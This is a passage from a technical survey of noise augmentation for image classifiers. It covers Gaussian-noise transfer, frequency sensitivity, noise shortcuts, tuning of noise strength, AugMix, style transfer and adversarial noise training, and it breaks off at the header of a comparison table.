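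In the field's best-known failure, Geirhos and colleagues found almost no transfer between salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, at strengths that reduced a network trained on clean images to chance accuracy. By the small-noise formula, training on one should help with the other, because both change each pixel independently and so have covariance matrices of nearly the same shape. The formula explains why noise training may not help with fog or blur, but it doesn't explain this result. The likely reason is that a network trained on strong noise can learn features specific to that noise, such as ways of ignoring pure black and white pixels, which are useless against uniform noise.

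Bishop's simplification also needs a flexible model, plenty of data and training that reaches the minimum. Away from the minimum, the term with $f-y$ remains. Rifai and colleagues warn that this term can be negative and reward high curvature instead of smoothing the function. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) found that the corresponding term matters in modern image networks. That paper studied noise added to the weights, so its result is only indirect evidence about noisy inputs.

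Many networks are also not smooth. The common ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at an input of zero, where it does not exist. A network of these units computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. The Taylor expansion describes only the piece that contains the training example, so it can't predict the network's output when noise moves the input across several creases.

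Finally, the derivation assumes that the corruption averages to zero. Blur, fog and loss of contrast change an image systematically, so the slope term $g^\top\delta$ does not cancel, and the average change matters as well as the covariance.

### Gaussian noise and image frequencies

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) looked for the sensitive directions of real image networks using the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and carry its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail.

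Their Fourier heat map shows a network's error rate for each wave pattern. To make one, they add a single wave of fixed strength to many test images, with a random sign, and record how often the network is wrong. They repeat this for every frequency and plot the error rates on a square with the lowest frequencies in the centre. In the derivation's terms, each wave is a direction in input space, and the map shows how easily a disturbance in that direction changes the network's answer.

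Yin and colleagues made heat maps showing how sensitive networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, were to different frequencies. The network trained on clean images was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise augmentation, with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.1, made it much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet.

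Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the counterpart of ImageNet-C for these small photographs, changed accordingly. The table gives percentages correct, averaged over the five severities.

| Test images | Clean training | Gaussian noise augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 |
| Speckle noise | 70 | 92 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 |
| JPEG compression | 80 | 91 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 |
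| Fog | 90 | 72 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 |

Average accuracy over all the corruptions rose from 77% to 83%, but the error rate on fog nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would miss this increase. The mean corruption error, measured here relative to the clean-trained network, fell only from 100 to 98 because it is based on proportional changes in error.

White noise has this effect, even though it is equally strong at all frequencies, because images vary much more at low frequencies than at high ones. The noise hides the faint fine detail but leaves the broad shapes visible, so the network comes to depend on those shapes.

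The two-feature example illustrates this if feature 1 stays the same and feature 2 is made ten times fainter, so that it equals $0.1y$ plus noise of variance 0.001. After clean training, the two features contribute equally to the output. If training adds white noise of variance 0.1 to both, feature 1 contributes 98% of the output. Its weight rises from 0.476 to 0.820, so any later disturbance of feature 1 changes the output 1.7 times as much as it would after clean training.

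Yin and colleagues also tested this explanation without noise augmentation, by placing a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies. Accuracy rose from 57% to 88% on glass blur, but fell from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on contrast. Relying on low frequencies therefore brings some of the same gains and losses even when the network was not trained on noise.

Training on Gaussian noise doesn't always lower accuracy on fog and contrast. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise only to a random square patch of each training image. They trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet using DINOv2, a method for training image networks without labels. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 21.7% to 48.7%. It also rose slightly on fog, from 38.4% to 40.2%, and on contrast, from 45.8% to 47.8%. Accuracy on some blurs fell slightly, for example from 33.8%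 to 32.7% on defocus blur.

Leaving most of each image clean may have preserved the network's use of fine detail. But the training method also differed, and clean accuracy rose by 0.6 points, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the patch. Developers should therefore measure the effect on fog and contrast for their own model instead of assuming a loss.

### The fog-noise experiment

If training on Gaussian noise fails on fog because the noise has the wrong frequencies, training on noise with the right frequencies should help. Yin and colleagues measured how much the benchmark's fog changes CIFAR-10 images at each frequency, on average. They then generated random "fog noise" with the same typical strength at each frequency and trained a network with it.

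The network was less accurate on fog than the clean-trained network at every severity. It scored 90.9% against 96.1% at severity 1, and 46.3% against 74.3% at severity 5. The training had still worked in a narrow sense, because the heat map showed that the network had become less sensitive to individual low-frequency waves.

A frequency spectrum leaves out much of fog's appearance. It gives the average strength of each wave, but not where its crests fall, how the waves combine, or how the corruption depends on the underlying image. Fog adds a pale cloud pattern to the scene and reduces its contrast, whereas noise with the same spectrum adds random blotches that lighten some areas and darken others.

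Yin and colleagues also suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with only moderate loss, because images carry relatively little of their content there, but that ignoring low frequencies would discard much of the information it needs. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) similarly attributes the failure to the destruction of natural image statistics. The results fit both explanations. Severity-1 fog barely affects the clean-trained network, so the five-point loss there suggests that training on fog noise made the network worse at recognising images in general.

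An augmentation can match a corruption's summary statistics, such as its total variance or even its full frequency spectrum, without resembling the corruption. A developer who builds noise from measured statistics therefore still has to test the trained model on examples of the actual corruption.

### Noise as a shortcut

In some datasets, the noise carries information about the answer, so the model can use the noise itself as a cue. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a cue that works on the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

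Training on one noise can fail on another when the classes come from different recording conditions. If a clinic records its patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another, a classifier can learn to tell the rooms apart. *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (Amiri, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work from the same group on two widely used datasets of disordered speech. Classifiers trained to detect the disorder did considerably better on the parts of the recordings without speech than on the speech itself.

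Amiri and colleagues built a controlled version of this problem. They added background noise to 5,531 recordings of angry, neutral, sad and happy speech, using a different noise for each emotion, from a kitchen, a park, a meeting or a cafeteria. They trained a classifier on features from wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network. The classifier scored 59.3% when trained and tested on clean speech, compared with 25% for chance.

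At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, where the speech had ten times the power of the noise, the classifier scored 94.4% on noisy test recordings and 28.2% on clean ones. It had learned to recognise the noise and almost nothing about emotion. It scored well on the noisy test set because that set paired noises with emotions in the same way as the training set. Even at 20 decibels, where the speech had a hundred times the power of the noise, the scores were 82.5% and 44.2%. A higher score on noisy speech than on clean speech is a warning sign, because it should not happen if the model relies on the speech alone.

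Ordinary noise augmentation doesn't solve this. Amiri and colleagues added noise to each recording from one other class, chosen at random in each epoch. At 10 decibels, the scores were still 86.8% on noisy speech and 37.1% on clean speech, even though they used the exact noise signals. They suggest that the model learns to ignore the changing added noise and continues to use the original noise, which stays the same.

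Adding noise from all the other classes to every recording, so that each one contained all four noises, closed the gap between noisy and clean speech. With the exact noise signals, the scores were 44.7% on noisy speech and 45.8% on clean speech. Clean accuracy was still well below 59.3%, probably in part because four layers of noise obscure the speech. In practice, developers have to estimate the noise from pauses in the recordings. With these estimates, the gap closed at 20 decibels but not at 10, where the scores were 50.1% and 37.9%.

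Removing the noise with speech-enhancement software before training did not help either. In one case the classifier scored 85.4% on enhanced test recordings but 31.1% on clean speech. Since 85.4% is far more than the classifier can achieve from clean speech, the software must have left traces of the noise or added artefacts that differed between the classes.

Noise can also become a shortcut when a network trains without labels. In many forms of self-supervised learning, a program makes two altered copies, or views, of each image by cropping it and changing its colours. The network then learns to give the two views similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe the image for later tasks. If the original image is noisy, both views contain the same noise pattern, and the network can match them partly by that pattern instead of by what the image shows.

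Van Assel and colleagues analysed this for linear models trained on data in which some components carry the signal and others only noise. With labels, a model given enough data learns to ignore the noise components under any augmentation, because they don't help to predict the label. Without labels, the model learns to ignore them only if the augmentation varies them strongly enough, however much data there is. The result for labelled data assumes that the noise is unrelated to the label, which was not the case in the emotion experiment.

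Patil and Wang (2026), in *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation*, describe a practical remedy called SEANA. It gives the two views different noise, in four steps:

1. It learns a transformation of pixel brightness that makes the noise about equally strong in dark and bright areas.
2. An existing denoising network estimates the clean image on the transformed scale.
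3. The program adds fresh Gaussian noise to each view separately.
4. It reverses the transformation, so that the new noise resembles the original noise.

Patil and Wang measured how much the embeddings depended on noise by comparing the embeddings of eight noisy versions of each clean test image. Under strong Gaussian noise, differences in noise alone accounted for 11.5% of the variation in the embeddings after standard training and 6.3% with SEANA. They measured accuracy by training a simple linear classifier on the embeddings. When SimCLR, a common self-supervised method, was trained on strongly noisy CIFAR-10 images, SEANA raised accuracy on clean images from 27.5% to 42.2%.

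Another experiment used 32,266 real microscope images of single cells to test how well models identify each cell's stage of division. SimCLR's accuracy rose from 46.9% to 75.5%. Four other methods improved by 3.6 to 27.5 points, and all five ended at 74% to 76%.

Adding fresh, separate noise to each view brought nearly all of SEANA's gain. SimCLR scored 74.2% with fresh noise but no transformation. With the transformation and denoising but no fresh noise, it scored 47.3%, about the same as with standard training. This fits the shortcut explanation, although some of the improvement could come from more varied training images.

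The form of the noise mattered more for BYOL, which learns from matching views without contrasting different images. Its accuracy fell from 63.4% to 46.5% when the fresh noise did not match the original, and rose to 75.7% when it did. SEANA assumes the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it isn't designed for correlated noise.

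## Choosing how much noise to add

Even the simplest noise augmentation, adding Gaussian noise to images, involves several choices. The developer sets the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise, either as a fixed value or by drawing it from a range. The developer also decides how many training images to leave clean, whether to start from a pretrained network, and whether to add noise to the whole image or only a patch. These choices strongly affect whether the training makes the model more robust to corruptions other than Gaussian noise.

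### Strong noise on half the images

In 2020, Rusak and colleagues tried many noise strengths. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 30 to 90 epochs, starting at the low learning rate where the original training ended. They left half of each batch clean. The best single strength was about 0.5, higher than that of the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (0.38). The table compares the percent accuracy of the model trained at this strength with that of the model described earlier, for which they drew the strength at random from the benchmark's own five.

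| Noise in training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | 12 non-noise corruptions | 3 noise corruptions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Single strength, 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 58.6 |
| The benchmark's five strengths | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 65.2 |

The last column follows from the two before it, because all 15 corruptions count equally. For the single strength, it is

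$$\frac{15\times 49.4-12\times 47.1}{3}=58.6$$

The published accuracies for the individual noises, 58%, 59% and 57%, agree with this.

The two noise-trained models scored almost the same overall, but the one trained on the benchmark's own noise strengths was 6.6 points better on noise and 1.9 points worse on everything else. A developer who chose between them by their accuracy on noise would have picked the one that generalised less.

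Rusak and colleagues conclude that a single well-chosen strength is enough and that sampling from several can hurt. The table alone can't establish this, because the five strengths average only 0.20, so the second model trained on noise that was weaker on average as well as more varied.

The gains from the single strength were also uneven. Accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on glass blur, from 45% to 55% on pixelation and from 53% to 62% on JPEG compression. It rose by only two points on snow, stayed the same on brightness and contrast, and fell from 46% to 44% on fog. This pattern is consistent with the noise mainly teaching the network to rely less on fine detail.

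### Why the 2018 result was so different

Rusak and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise alone raised accuracy on impulse noise from 24% to 57%. Two years earlier, Geirhos and colleagues had found almost no transfer between salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise. Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference to the much stronger noise used in the earlier study.

The difference in training strength is smaller than it first appears, at least at the intermediate level tabulated earlier. Uniform noise between −0.35 and 0.35 has a standard deviation of 0.20. On pictures with the contrast cut to 30%, it was about as harmful as noise with a standard deviation of 0.67 on a normal picture, which is a third stronger than 0.5. The tests differed more in difficulty. The clean-trained network in the 2018 study was at chance on both noises, while ResNet-50 still got about 27% of the benchmark's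 noisy images right, where chance is 0.1%.

Clean training images probably helped too, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the 2018 networks that trained on every distortion but one also saw ordinary colour photographs and still failed on the missing noise. Another difference is that Rusak and colleagues started from a pretrained network. When they trained one from scratch with Gaussian noise for 120 epochs, it did worse than the fine-tuned one. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

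### Noise on every image

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) instead trained an Inception v3 image network from scratch, adding noise to every image and drawing $\sigma$ uniformly between zero and a maximum. Clean accuracy fell from 75.9% without noise to 75.5% with a maximum of 0.1, 74.2% with 0.4 and 72.4% with 0.8.

With a maximum of 0.4, average accuracy on nine non-noise corruptions rose from 46.4% to 49.4%, although accuracy on fog and contrast fell by about six points each. These figures come from corruptions applied in memory, just before the network received the image. The published ImageNet-C files are also JPEG-compressed, which mattered a great deal.

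Compressing the Gaussian-noise images lowered the clean-trained network's accuracy from 40.3% to 36.6%, but lowered the noise-trained network's from 67.5% to 40.3%. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network fell from 57% to 10%. People can hardly see the difference between the compressed and uncompressed images. The noise-trained network had evidently adapted so closely to uncompressed noise that a slight change to the noise removed most of the benefit of training on it.

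Rusak and colleagues used the compressed files, and their model kept a large advantage on noise. With Gaussian noise excluded, average accuracy on those files rose by about nine points in their study and four in the study by Ford and colleagues. The two groups used different networks, so the training recipe may not explain the whole difference. Most photographs in use are compressed, so it makes sense to test a model on noise both with and without compression.

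The right strength also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, with its 32-pixel images, Ford and colleagues found that a maximum strength of 0.1 raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 76.3% to 81.2%, but a maximum of 0.4 lowered it to 74.7%. Accuracy on images with reduced contrast fell from 92.2% to 58.9% at 0.1 and 41.5% at 0.4. Large photographs can probably tolerate stronger noise because an object covers many more pixels, so the network can average out much of the noise.

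### Overfitting to one strength

A network can overfit to the strength of the noise as well as to its type. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, called this $\sigma$-overfitting. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch, adding noise of a fixed strength to either every image or half of each batch, and searched for the best strength in each case. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The corrupted test sets include noise.

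| Images with noise | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet subset, clean | ImageNet subset, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| All | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Half | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |

On the ImageNet subset, adding noise to every training image lowered accuracy on corrupted images at every strength tested, though only slightly at the weakest, 0.001. Adding noise to half the images instead raised accuracy on corrupted images by 7.7 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.8 points.

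Kireev and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of strength 0.05 on every image and measured its loss at strengths from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose on both sides. The network did worse on clean images than on images with the amount of noise it had trained on.

The explanation is geometric. For an image with $d$ pixel values, the squared length of the noise $\delta$ is a sum of $d$ squares, each averaging $\sigma^2$. When $d$ is large, chance variations mostly cancel in the sum, so

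$$\|\delta\|\approx\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

and the length typically varies by only about $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. At $\sigma=0.05$, the noise therefore has a length of about 2.77, give or take 0.035. Almost all the noisy copies of an image lie in a thin shell around it. Training on them makes the loss low in the shell but does not constrain it inside, where the clean image and its less noisy versions are.

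Leaving half the images clean adds the centre of the shell to the training data, but no images between the centre and the shell. In the ImageNet experiment, the half-clean network's loss peaked at a noise strength of about 0.2, where it was 1.6 times as high as at 0.45. This gap may also be why the model that Rusak and colleagues trained at 0.5 did worse on the benchmark's noise than the one trained on the benchmark's strengths. Those strengths, 0.08 to 0.38, lie between clean images and the noise that the first model was trained on.

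Larger networks may make the problem worse. In *Training Image Derivatives*, Avrutskiy (2023) trained networks to locate the corners of a cube in small pictures, adding noise of strength 0.055 to every training picture. The error on clean test pictures was 1.9% for a network with 1.5 million weights, 2.5% with 4 million and 4.0% with 12 million. As the networks grew, error on the noisy training pictures fell slowly, while error at other noise strengths rose. Avrutskiy concluded that the larger networks had fitted the specific amount of noise used in training. The networks were fully connected and predicted coordinates, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers.

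### Drawing the strength from a range

Varying $\sigma$ fills the space between the clean image and the shell. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, combined this with a second change to the training objective:

$$L(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim U[0,\sigma_{\max}]}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[D\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\big]$$

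The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. For the second, the program draws a noise strength, makes a noisy copy of the image and compares the network's class probabilities $p_\theta$ for the two versions. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Every training step therefore includes the clean image, and about two noisy copies of it are enough in practice.

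When the noise is weak, varying its strength makes little difference compared with fixing it. The second term is then proportional to the average of $\sigma^2$, which is $\sigma_{\max}^2/3$, so a fixed strength of $0.58\,\sigma_{\max}$ would give the same penalty. Using a range can only help if some of the noise is strong enough for the weak-noise approximation to fail, which is also where $\sigma$-overfitting occurs.

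Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis report accuracy on noise corruptions 4.2 to 18.4% higher than with adversarial training and several augmentation methods. This gain comes from varying the noise strength and using the consistency term together, and it applies to corruptions similar to the training noise. A range of strengths is therefore a good choice when the model will meet noise of unknown strength. When the noise is mainly meant to make the model robust to other corruptions, the 2020 results support using a single strong noise level and leaving half the images clean.

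### Whole images or patches

Another way to keep clean content in training is to add noise to only part of each image. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) placed a square of Gaussian noise at a random position. A very large square amounts to ordinary noise augmentation, while a small square with very strong noise resembles Cutout, which blanks out part of the image. On ImageNet, squares of up to 250 pixels and strengths of up to 1.0 generally worked best. The images were 224 pixels wide, so the noise sometimes covered most of the picture.

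A ResNet-50 trained without noise had a clean accuracy of 76.4% and a mean corruption error of 75.3%. With noise on the whole image, these were 75.6% and 73.9%, and with noise in patches, 76.0% and 71.4%. On CIFAR-10, noise in patches raised clean accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6%, while whole-image noise lowered it to 94.1%. When noise corruptions are excluded from the CIFAR-10 mean corruption error, whole-image noise hardly changed it and noise in patches cut it by 14%.

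Training with noise patches seems to avoid the usual loss of accuracy on fog. In a comparison by Rusak and colleagues, the patch-trained ResNet-50 scored 54% on fog, compared with 46% for the clean-trained network and 44% for their own model trained at strength 0.5. But averaged over the 12 non-noise corruptions, the patch-trained network scored 43.7% and their model scored 47.1%. Lopes and colleagues trained the patch network from scratch, so this comparison doesn't show which method would do better from the same starting point.

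### Shares, schedules and transformers since 2025

A model may need far fewer noisy training images than the common share of one half to become robust to the noise it trains on. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with nine shares of noisy images, from 0% to 100%, and repeated each setting ten times. They used Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and Gaussian blur. Corrupting about 10% of the training images gave most of the improvement on test images with the same corruption, and larger shares of strong corruption tended to raise the loss on clean images.

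Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues also found a higher loss with Gaussian noise of strength 0.5 than with weaker noise, and suggest that the stronger noise over-regularises the network. But they tested each model at the strength it was trained on, so the model trained with the strongest noise also had the hardest test. Their results are useful for choosing the share, but provide little evidence about which strength transfers best.

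Noisy images can also be kept in separate epochs. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) added noise to every image in one epoch out of five and left the other epochs clean. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Because the sudden switches can make training unstable, they rescaled the updates in noisy epochs to 40% of the average gradient size in the last clean epoch.

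This schedule gave better results on clean, corrupted and stylistically altered images than training on clean images first and noisy ones later, or the reverse. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that a long phase of either clean or noisy images makes the network forget what it learned from the other kind. They also found that impulse noise worked better for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, while Gaussian noise worked better for transformers. A developer who switches to a transformer should therefore tune the noise again.

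Two methods for training without labels start with easier images and end with noisy ones. In *Ditch the Denoiser* (2025), DINOv2 trains for 140 epochs on denoised images and then for 60 on the noisy originals, with a separate learning-rate schedule for the second stage. Zhang and colleagues begin with only the low frequencies of each image, then switch to full images with noise patches added. They add the noise because the first stage makes the network rely more on high frequencies, and the noise counteracts that. In both methods, the noise comes after the network has learned useful features, as it does in fine-tuning.

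Vision transformers can also fail to transfer robustness from one corruption to another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes separate fine-tuning runs on three levels of Gaussian noise and three of Gaussian blur, each with 10,000 images. Within each type, training on the strongest level gave the best accuracy on new images with that corruption. Training on noise neither helped nor harmed accuracy on blur, and vice versa. Choosing a level by accuracy on the training corruption alone would have favored the strongest one, with no benefit for the other type.

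Work on vision-language models has so far used gentler settings. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a recipe that draws noise strengths between 0.01 and 0.15, adds noise to 70% of the images and fine-tunes for only three epochs. Which weights were trained also mattered. Training the layer that connects the image network to the language model helped one model, MiniGPT-4, but increased overfitting in two others.

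Even a single network may not have one best noise strength. Preble and colleagues, who added noise to activations instead of pixels, found that the best strength depended on how they modified the test images, and that it was higher for stronger adversarial attacks.

### A tuning procedure

The following procedure for image classifiers keeps the final test corruptions out of every choice.

1. Set the test corruptions aside and tune on others, such as the four that come with ImageNet-C for this purpose. Kireev and colleagues found that tuning on separate validation corruptions led to the same results as tuning on the test corruptions, so little is lost.
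2. Start from a pretrained network with a low learning rate and leave half of each batch clean. Fine-tune a control without noise for the same number of epochs.
3. Try several fixed strengths, each about double the last. For large photographs, 0.05 to 0.8 is a reasonable range, and small images need weaker noise. If the best value is at either end, extend the range.
4. Reject any model whose clean accuracy is below a minimum set in advance, as Lopes and colleagues did. They then chose the model most robust to Gaussian noise. It is safer to choose by average accuracy on the tuning corruptions other than noise, because a better noise score can go with worse transfer.
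5. Measure the chosen model's loss on images with Gaussian noise, from zero to well above the training strength. If it peaks in between, train another model with strengths drawn from a range that starts at zero, and compare the two on the same tuning corruptions.
6. Run the final test once, and report accuracy on noise separately from accuracy on everything else.

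## Widening the range of augmentations

Even well-tuned Gaussian noise leaves a network weak on some corruptions. Rusak and colleagues' best Gaussian-trained model did not improve on brightness or contrast and lost accuracy on fog. Researchers usually respond by training on a wider range of altered images, hoping the network will also tolerate alterations it has never seen.

The simplest way to widen the range is to add more types of corruption. Weak noise makes a network less sensitive only in the directions that the noise moves the input, and more types cover more directions. Adding types can still give disappointing results, as it did in Mu and Gilmer's tests on handwritten digits.

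A program can also combine simple operations at random, so that the network rarely sees the same alteration twice and can't learn to undo a particular one. Another approach is to replace the textures in an image so that the network learns to recognise objects by their shape. This should make it more robust, because noise, blur and compression damage fine texture more than outlines. A second network can learn which noise causes the classifier the most errors, so that training focuses on those errors. Finally, a program can perturb all frequencies in an image, to keep the network from becoming robust to high-frequency corruptions by relying more on low frequencies.

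### AutoAugment and AugMix

AutoAugment (2018) uses reinforcement learning to search for the combinations of simple image operations that give the best accuracy on a chosen task. The operations include rotating, shifting, solarising (inverting the bright pixels) and posterising (reducing the number of brightness levels).

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, replaced the search with random choices. For each training image, their program does the following:

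1. It builds three chains of one to three randomly chosen operations, each at a random strength, and applies each chain to the original image.
2. It averages the three results with random weights that sum to one.
3. It blends this average with the original image, giving the original a random share between 0 and 1.
4. It repeats the whole process to get a second altered copy.

A long chain of operations can distort an image beyond recognition. AugMix keeps the image recognisable by averaging the chains' outputs with the original. On average, the original makes up half of the final image and each chain only a sixth.

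The training objective adds a consistency loss to the usual loss on the original image:

$$L(p_0,y)+\lambda\cdot\tfrac13\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|M)\big],\qquad M=\tfrac13(p_0+p_1+p_2)$$

Here $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the network's class probabilities for the original and the two altered copies, $M$ is their average, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The term in brackets, divided by three, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is zero when the three predictions agree and never exceeds $\log 3$, so a single badly distorted copy can't dominate the training. Processing three images instead of one roughly triples the computation per step.

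An experiment on CIFAR-10-C with a Wide ResNet, a wider version of a common image network, measured how each part of the method affects accuracy. Accuracy was 73.1% with standard training, 76.1% with AutoAugment and 83.0% with random chains alone. Adding the consistency loss to the random chains raised it to 85.3%. Mixing the chains without that loss gave 86.9%, and the full method gave 88.8%. Randomness therefore accounted for most of the gain. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, rising from 94.8% to 95.1%.

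On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4% and raised clean accuracy from 76.1% to 77.6%. AutoAugment reached an mCE of 72.7% and a clean accuracy of 77.2%. Random policies built from the same operations, without mixing or the consistency loss, lowered mCE only to 76.1%, so AutoAugment's searched policy outperformed them here. The baseline mCE of 80.6% is higher than the 76.7% in most other work because the AugMix experiments used different code, so only changes from the baseline are comparable.

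### Changing the texture

Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of a painting. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues used it to make a stylised copy of ImageNet, in which a cat keeps its outline but has the brushwork of a random picture instead of fur. Training on both the originals and the stylised copies lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%. The training makes the network rely less on fur, which is a good clue to a cat in a clean photograph.

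Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, apply style transfer to computer-generated pictures. They use a fast method called adaptive instance normalisation, which works on the features that a pretrained network computes from the photograph, $c$, and the painting, $s$:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s)$$

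For each feature channel, the formula replaces the photograph's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ with those of the painting. A decoder network turns the result back into an image. The program chooses among 1,000 paintings and varies the strength of the effect at random.

The generated pictures come from a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. Such pictures tend to have good shapes but slightly unnatural textures, and Siedel and colleagues expected random textures to do less harm than unnatural ones. Stylising every generated CIFAR-10 picture raised the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of realism where lower is better, from 2.5 to 52. Yet the stylised pictures were better for training. On CIFAR-100, with 70% generated pictures, clean accuracy was highest when the program stylised 40% of them, and robustness was highest at 50%. Stylising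 generated pictures also helped more than stylising real ones.

The full method reached accuracies of 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.86% on a corrupted set of small ImageNet images, the best results as of December 2025. It needs a million generated images per dataset, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 real ones. The more varied content of the generated images may account for part of the gain, and the results cover only small images.

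DeepAugment, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020), changes texture in a less controlled way. It uses two networks that output images, one built to enlarge pictures and one to compress them. It zeroes, negates or transposes some of their weights and distorts the signals passing between layers. A photograph passed through either altered network comes out with odd colours, smears and patterns, but the object usually remains recognisable.

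Before training, the program uses each network to make one distorted copy of the training set. The classifier then trains on the originals and both copies, which triples the number of images and requires storage for the copies. The mCE fell from 76.7% to 60.4%, and clean accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.7%. Either network alone gave a smaller gain, with an mCE of 64.0% for the enlarging network and 67.0% for the compressing one.

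A variant called Noise2Net avoids the stored copies by passing each image through a small untrained network with fresh random weights. It did about as well as the original method on drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, so the trained networks don't seem essential.

### Learning the worst noise

Rusak and colleagues developed adversarial noise training, in which a small generator network learns the noise that most confuses the classifier while the classifier learns to resist it. With $g_\phi$ for the generator and $z$ for its random input, the objective is

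$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+g_\phi(z))),\,y\big)\big]$$

The program rescales the noise to a fixed length, matching that of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Otherwise, the generator could succeed just by making the noise stronger.

The generator's filters determine what kind of noise it can learn. 1×1 filters use only the random numbers at a pixel to compute its noise, so the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, though not necessarily Gaussian. Using 3×3 filters in one layer instead lets the noise at neighbouring pixels vary together, which produces small blotches and streaks. To keep the task about equally hard, Rusak and colleagues roughly halved the length of this correlated noise.

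Training alternates between updating the classifier and updating the generator. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from saved earlier versions, which keeps the classifier from forgetting noises it has already learned to handle. Three times per epoch, a newly trained generator replaces the old one in case the old one has stopped finding new weaknesses. Fine-tuning took 80 epochs.

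Adversarial noise training made the classifier far more tolerant of independent noise. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to change its answer was 137, compared with 75 after ordinary Gaussian training and 39 after clean training. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 51.1%, compared with 49.4% for Gaussian training, at the same clean accuracy of about 76%. Without replay, adversarial noise training averaged 48.9% on ImageNet-C, slightly worse than Gaussian training.

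Nearly all of the advantage over Gaussian training was on the benchmark's noise corruptions. On the other twelve corruptions, accuracy was 47.7% with 1×1 filters, 47.0% with 3×3 filters and 47.1% with fixed Gaussian noise. The correlated noise raised accuracy on snow from 35% to 39%, probably because the learned streaks look like snowflakes, but lowered it on zoom blur from 42% to 38%. For a developer who mainly wants transfer to corruptions other than noise, the generator adds considerable complexity for little benefit.

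### The methods compared

Hendrycks et al. and Rusak et al. started from the same clean-trained ResNet-50 scores, so their results fit in one table. The last five columns are corruption errors in percent, so lower is better.

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
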